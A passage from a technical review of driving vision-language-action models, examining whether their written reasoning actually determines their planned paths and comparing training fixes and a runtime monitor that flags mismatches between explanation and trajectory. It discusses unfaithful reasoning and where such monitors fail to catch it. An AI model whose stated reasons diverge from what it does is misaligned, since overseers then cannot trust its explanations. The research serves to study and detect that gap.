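| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

ORION called for a left or right move too rarely to give a result.

AutoVLA's text agrees with its path about nine times out of ten, yet changing the meaning of that text barely moves the path. The text and path probably agree because both depend on the navigation command AutoVLA receives. A command to turn left can produce both the words "turn left" and a left turn. In *VLADriveBench*, ORION's text and path also showed high agreement, and its path also responded little to the text's meaning.

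The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that the models' stated direction gives almost no information about where they will go. However, the endpoint is probably the wrong thing to measure for many of Alpamayo's manoeuvres.

*Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset that crosses no lane line, and an out-of-lane nudge as a brief crossing followed by a return to the original lane. A car that does either correctly may be back in the middle of its lane after 6.4 seconds. By then, the shape of the road largely determines where the path ends, because the model measures positions relative to the direction the car was facing at the start.

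Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second nudges half a metre to the left in a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres. After 6.4 seconds, the bend alone has moved it 4.1 metres to the right. Even if the car is still half a metre left of the lane centre, its path ends 3.6 metres to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction. On a straight road, a car that starts one degree off the lane direction and then follows the lane would end 1.1 metres to one side, which is also more than the nudge.

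This criticism is a judgment that nobody has tested by rescoring the 155 scenes. It draws on a more general warning from Yu and colleagues that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. When they gave four language models the path's position relative to its lane, all four became better at spotting mismatches between text and path. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

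Human annotators in that study found 74% consistency for Alpamayo 1.5, far higher than the 46% here, but the 74% figure also covers decisions about speed and lane keeping, and excludes unreliable explanations. Neither figure measures how often the model carries out a nudge it has announced.

The endpoint is a fairer test for AutoVLA. Its typical "left" and "right" endpoints are seven metres apart, which suggests that most of its statements were about turns, and a turn does leave the car on the stated side.

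Some of Alpamayo's contradictions must still be real. In the truck example, the road was the same both times, so a bend can't explain why the path didn't change when the text changed from right to left. The researchers could make the same comparison on a larger scale, because the mistake edit already turns "left" into "right" in otherwise identical scenes. They could report whether the path moved to the right at its widest point, and by how much.

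### "Weakly coupled" and "strongly causal"

*VLADriveBench* describes the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 as strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues include the same model in their finding of weak coupling. Their measurements conflict much less than these descriptions suggest. Both studies found that changing the meaning of the text changes 1.5's path, and that this affects 1.5 more than R1. In the KAIST data, the effect was six to seven times larger in 1.5 than in R1 for swaps and negations, and 1.3 times larger for mistakes.

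The first difference is how the studies measured the effect. The Uber researchers measured its reliability by dividing the average change by its variation, a measure called Cohen's d. They got about −1.0 for texts that told the car to stop, which is a large effect by convention, but a small shift can score highly on this measure if it happens nearly every time. Manalu and colleagues compared the size of the effect with the effect of blanking the cameras.

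In metres, the two results are fairly close. The text about a stationary car shortened 1.5's two-second plan by 0.39 metres, equivalent to a deceleration of about 0.2 metres per second squared. Over 6.4 seconds, that deceleration would shift the path by 1.3 metres on average, about twice the 0.60 metres that the KAIST researchers measured for negations. The comparison is rough because their figure includes sideways movement and decisions other than stopping, and they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The 20-metre gap in *VLADriveBench* built up over almost six seconds of driving, whereas Manalu and colleagues changed one plan at a time.

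The two studies also used different images. The smaller effect on real recordings fits the Uber researchers' suspicion that CARLA exaggerates the influence of the text, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

Manalu and colleagues write that R1 and 1.5 differ only in their final training, but 1.5 also has a newer backbone and additional training data. Their comparison, like the Uber one, therefore can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

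Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and often found that the trajectory improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Reinforcement learning may still have strengthened the link between the reasoning text and the trajectory, but it seems to have improved the trajectory partly through something other than the text.

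The last difference is the direction of motion. *VLADriveBench* measured only how far forward the car went, and the KAIST test of stated directions looked only at left and right. Alpamayo 1.5's text might affect its speed but have little effect on its steering. Cercola and colleagues found that 1.5's steering depends relatively more on the images than its speed does, which would fit this explanation. The KAIST researchers could check it with their existing data by splitting each shift in the path into forward and sideways parts.

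## Neuro-Symbolic Drive and its alternatives: making the stated reason match the motion

Many driving models, such as AutoVLA and Poutine, learn to write explanations from a larger model's guesses about why a human driver acted. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human driver with a rule-based planner, a program whose log records which rule made it brake. Foutter and colleagues instead reward a model when its text matches its path. Yu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and check whether its plans match its stated reasons.

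### From a planner's log to a sentence

Gao and colleagues ran three rule-based planners in simulation on 520 nuPlan scenarios. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) follows the lane and adjusts its speed to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead. IDM-MOBIL adds rules for changing lanes. PDM-Closed generates several candidate paths, rejects the unsafe ones and picks the best of those left. For each type of scene, the researchers used the planner that drove best and kept only runs in which the car didn't collide with anything or leave the road.

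Each run of the planner produces a path and a log of the planner's internal state. Software removes loop counters and other programming details from the log, then sorts the rest into four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the options considered and the decision. This sorted log becomes the reasoning text, and the path becomes the trajectory that follows it.

In one published sample, the car is travelling at 4.3 metres per second towards a red light 11.6 metres away. The figures fit IDM, which in its standard form sets

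acceleration = a_max × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed (10 metres per second), s the gap ahead and s* the gap the planner wants, which is 12.9 metres. If a_max is 1 metre per second squared, the result is 1 − 0.035 − 1.237 = −0.27, close to the −0.28 in the log. The text for this step is "Gap tight (11.6m vs 12.9m needed)", followed by the deceleration. The same calculation repeats every half second:

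| Step ending at | Gap at the start | Gap wanted | Acceleration (m/s²) | Waypoint at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 11.6 m | 12.9 m | −0.28 | 2.17 m |
| 1.0 s | 9.4 m | 12.4 m | −0.75 | 4.27 m |
| 1.5 s | 7.3 m | 11.0 m | −1.25 | 6.18 m |
| 2.0 s | 5.4 m | 8.8 m | −1.61 | 7.78 m |
| 5.0 s | 1.1 m | 1.1 m | −0.10 | 10.57 m |

These labels give the planner's real reason for braking, but putting that reason into words can still introduce errors. A longer version of the same text calls the 12.9 metres a "safe stopping distance", but a car at this speed braking at 3 metres per second squared stops in about 3 metres. The 12.9 metres is the gap the planner prefers.

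The text also includes a count of 37 objects within detection range. nuPlan gives rule-based planners the positions of other road users directly, so some of those objects may be behind the car, outside the view of a model with three forward-facing cameras. Alpamayo's developers tried to keep such claims out of their labels.

### Large gains, but no comparison with guessed reasons

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same scenes and paths with no reasoning, concise reasoning and detailed reasoning. The errors are over three seconds, and the miss rate is the share of paths beyond an error threshold:

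| Reasoning | ADE, 3 cameras | Misses, 3 cameras | ADE, 8 cameras | Misses, 8 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

Neuro-Symbolic Drive's reasoning cut the displacement error by about half, far more than the 13% that Alpamayo-R1's explanations achieved on hard scenes. The table of the red-light sample suggests that this is because the text already contains the path to within about ten centimetres. In the first step, for example, the gap shrinks from 11.6 to 9.4 metres because the car has moved 2.17 metres. A model that has written the gaps correctly can find the waypoints by subtraction. SimLingo's commentary also came from a rule-based expert, but it contained no such running calculation and brought no measurable gain.

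The experiment doesn't show whether true reasons work better than guessed ones. To test that, Gao and colleagues would have had to train another version on the same paths, using explanations that a language model wrote afterwards, ideally with as many numbers as the true ones. They also measured error against the planner's simulated path in open loop, so the results show how well the model imitates the planner, not how safely it drives.

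A decision can also be poor even when the stated reason for it is true. In scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the best of the three planners scored only 0.53 out of 1 on a composite of safety, progress and comfort. The model trained with IDM-MOBIL as its only teacher had a miss rate of about 30%.

### Do true labels make the model use its reasoning?

The log explains the planner's path, but it does not guarantee that the trained model's stated reason matches its motion, because the model is a different system with different inputs. In the red-light sample, the model's prompt shows the car slowing from 6.1 to 4.3 metres per second over two seconds. If the car kept braking at its current rate, it would stop after 9.0 metres, 1.6 metres short of the planner's path. The model could therefore learn to write a correct sentence about the red light and still predict most of the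 trajectory from the ego history. The numbers in the text probably make it easier for the model to use, but nobody has tested whether changing the 11.6 metres to 20 makes the car brake later.

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) gives each scene several correct paths so that the model can't infer the right one from the images alone. SimLingo's developers did the same for instructions. Software changes the timing of the expert's path to fit every other speed decision (stopping, slowing, keeping speed or accelerating) that the scene allows. It excludes decisions that would cause a collision or run a red light.

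The stated decision and the planned path disagreed in only 1.8% of frames. On Bench2Drive, the model had a driving score of 78.50, about the same as ORION's 77.74, so the added consistency did not obviously worsen its driving. However, the same deterministic rule both shaped the training and measured the agreement, and Zhang and colleagues describe the constraint as "learned and not guaranteed". The constraint also covers only speed. The code that carries the decision to the planner is the same whether the stated cause is a pedestrian or a red light, so the stated cause remains untested.

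### Rewarding a consistent chain

Foutter and colleagues divide a model's output into a chain. The model describes the scene (z₁), justifies a manoeuvre (z₂), names a meta-action for speed and steering (z₃) and then writes the waypoints (a). With x for the images and ego state, an ideally faithful model would generate them as

p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Each step depends only on the one before, so the images can affect the path only through the words. No practical planner could work exactly like this, but the researchers use the chain to decide what to check.

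They check five pairs: the scene description against the image, the justification against the scene description, the meta-action against the justification, and the waypoints against both the meta-action and the justification. A second model called Pinocchio estimates the probability qᵢ that each pair is consistent. Leaving out a term for correct format, the reward is

reward = −ADE + log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄ + log q₅

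If all five probabilities are 0.9, the consistency terms add up to −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.1, perhaps because the stated action is "slow down" and the path speeds up, the sum is −2.72. One such contradiction therefore lowers the reward as much as 2.2 metres of displacement error. Alpamayo's consistency reward compares only the stated manoeuvre with the path, whereas this reward can also penalize the mention of a cyclist who isn't in the image.

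Pinocchio was trained on 40,000 outputs labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, some of them deliberately corrupted. Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent examples, was 87% overall. It was lowest, at 78%, for judging whether a justification follows from the scene.

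### Why a consistent chain may still be unfaithful

Foutter and colleagues prove that a model faithful to their chain would always pass all five checks, but point out that a model can also pass without being faithful. For example, a model that takes its braking path from the ego history can still describe a cyclist, write that the car should yield, and pass every check.

Passing the checks is necessary for faithfulness only if we assume that each step follows sensibly from the last. A model might write "the light is red, so accelerate" and accelerate because of those words. Its reasoning would be faithful but would fail the checks. The reward therefore favours sensible reasoning as well as faithful reasoning, which is useful for driving but makes the score harder to interpret.

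### Effect on accuracy and on response to hazards

The researchers trained several versions on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 from Germany. Gemini judged consistency:

| Training | ADE | All checks passed | Scene fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for trajectory accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
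| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reward from Pinocchio and trajectory accuracy | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Adding Pinocchio to the trajectory reward raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points. It also raised the displacement error by 15 centimetres, or 3.7%, although the paper reports an increase of about 5%. Most of its advantage over the reward for expert-like reasoning comes from trajectories that match their stated reasons, while the expert-like reward produced more accurate scene descriptions. Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and graded the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's particular judgements.

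Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward based on swapping in other reasoning, which comes closer to testing whether the path depends on the text. Consistency was almost unchanged with this reward, at 43.9%. But consistency measures agreement between the text and the path, so it would not show any increase in how much the path relied on the text.

The robustness test used 66 German scenes into which Gemini had painted hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists. The Pinocchio-trained model's path was an appropriate response to the hazard in 31.8% of the scenes, compared with 24.2% for the version rewarded only for its trajectory and 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5. On the strictest measure, which also requires the reasoning to attribute the response to the hazard, the Pinocchio-trained model scored 7.6% and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.6%.

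The paper presents the last result as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the comparison is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The difference in paths is also small, at 21 scenes against 16 for the trajectory-only version. In 16 of those 21 scenes, the reasoning did not correctly account for the path's response. The model may have become somewhat more responsive, but the test is weak evidence that better reasoning was the cause. The model did not drive in closed loop in any of these tests.

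### Comparing words with waypoints while the car drives

Yu and colleagues built a monitor that works without retraining Alpamayo 1.5. It checks each of the model's explanations against the accompanying trajectory and raises an alarm if they don't match. Comparing the two is difficult because words such as "nudge left" refer to the lane, while waypoints are measured from the direction the car faced at the start.

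In one scene, the model's stated plan was to nudge left because a trash bin was encroaching on its lane. The car did move left by 1.5 metres relative to the lane's centre, from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left. The path's endpoint, 6.58 metres to the right, seems to contradict the plan only because the lane itself bends right.

To measure this shift, the monitor takes the possible lane routes ahead from a detailed map and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the waypoints. It then calculates how far left or right of that route each waypoint lies. A language model receives these offsets with the speeds, the raw positions and the explanation, and scores from 1 to 5 how well the explanation matches the motion. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. One possible weakness is that the monitor chooses the route to fit the path. If the car drifts into an exit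 lane by mistake, the monitor may select the exit route and register the car as keeping its lane.

Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on the 100 explanations that annotators had judged reliable, of which 26 did not match their trajectory:

| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 9 (35%) | 13 (18%) |
| Raw waypoints, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 (69%) | 15 (20%) |
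| Lane offsets, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 (81%) | 4 (5%) |
| Lane offsets, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 (81%) | 7 (9%) |
| Lane offsets, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 (88%) | 16 (22%) |
| Lane offsets, Jev 1.14 | 23 (88%) | 22 (30%) |

Lane offsets helped mainly by reducing false alarms on bends. The fixed rules are a reconstruction of the check that Alpamayo's developers used as a training reward. The original check may differ from the reconstruction, but if it was similarly inaccurate, the reward often penalized reasons that matched the motion and accepted ones that didn't.

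Some remaining errors come from missing information about other vehicles. Qwen raised an alarm when the written instruction was to keep distance from a slow vehicle ahead but the car sped up from 9.3 to 10.2 metres per second. The annotators considered this consistent and safe, but the monitor had no measurement of the gap.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. Alpamayo plans ten times a second, while Qwen took a median of 30.5 seconds per check and DeepSeek 3.75. Jev, which outputs probabilities without writing text, took 0.10 seconds but had the most false alarms. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus. They tried raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row. On the 92 cases with enough history, this cut Qwen's false alarms from 16 to 2 but reduced the mismatches it caught from 22 to 15.

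When tested as a safety warning, the lane-based monitor with Opus flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple rule that checked for road users within two seconds' reach flagged four of the unsafe trajectories and 33 of the safe ones. The monitor is a useful addition, but nobody has tested whether a car that acts on its alarms drives more safely.

### When fog changes both the words and the path

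A change in the model's stated reasoning might warn that its planned path has changed too. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded drives with clean images, then repeated each drive under each of eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two changes of brightness and two densities of fog. The path deviated from the original by 21.8 metres when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

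Each figure is the square root of the summed squared distances at the 64 waypoints, not the average distance between paths. If every waypoint moved by the same amount, 21.8 would mean a shift of 2.7 metres at each one, and 4.1 would mean half a metre.

A common cause could produce this result, so it doesn't establish that the reasoning controls the path. If fog hides the vehicle ahead, the visual features no longer represent it, so the text changes from "keep distance" to "keep lane", and the decoder, which uses the same features, plans a faster path. Where the fog hides nothing important, both stay the same. The words and the path would then change together even if neither affected the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves describe the relationship as correlational. Under the heaviest noise, the path deviated by 8.6 metres on their measure even when the text had not changed, so the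 disturbance can affect the path without altering the text.

Random numbers may also contribute. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but the model uses random numbers first to choose its words and then to start the trajectory, so a change in the text's length may change the trajectory's starting noise and lead to a different plan. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the model the foggy images with the text from the clear ones, while fixing the starting noise. The interventions in *VLADriveBench* suggest that R1's text has a small effect of its own.

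Priyadershi and Frtunikj also cut the reasoning off after one token, and average displacement error was 11.8% lower with the full text than without it. This is some evidence that writing the explanation helps R1, but the model had learned to plan after a complete explanation, so the error may have been higher without one only because the input was unfamiliar.

A changed explanation, used as an alarm, caught 65% of the deviations above 5 metres on their measure and gave false alarms in 10% of the other cases. It did better in light fog (77% and 4%) and worse under the heaviest noise (63% and 27%). However, the method needs the explanation for the same scene without the disturbance, which a car in fog doesn't have. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but Alpamayo's reasoning can also switch between decisions without any fog, which would cause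 false alarms.

### A matching reason can still be wrong about the road

In *VLADriveBench*, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps that didn't exist, and the car got stuck. Gao and colleagues' method would keep such errors out of the training labels, but a model trained on true labels can still misread an image. Foutter and colleagues' reward would discourage the error because one of its checks compares the description with the image, but 31% of their model's scene descriptions still failed that check. Yu and colleagues' monitor would not flag the error, because the car slows down as the text instructs.

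True labels ensure only that the model learned from real reasons. The consistency reward makes its explanations and trajectories match more often. The monitor detects many of the remaining mismatches, but it gives no warning when a dangerous trajectory matches its explanation. In a second set that Yu and colleagues took from hazardous scenes, five of the 15 unsafe trajectories matched their explanations. The monitor's evaluation on their main set excluded eight unsafe trajectories whose explanations annotators had already judged unreliable. On the road, no annotator could exclude such cases, so the car would also need a way to check the explanation against the scene.
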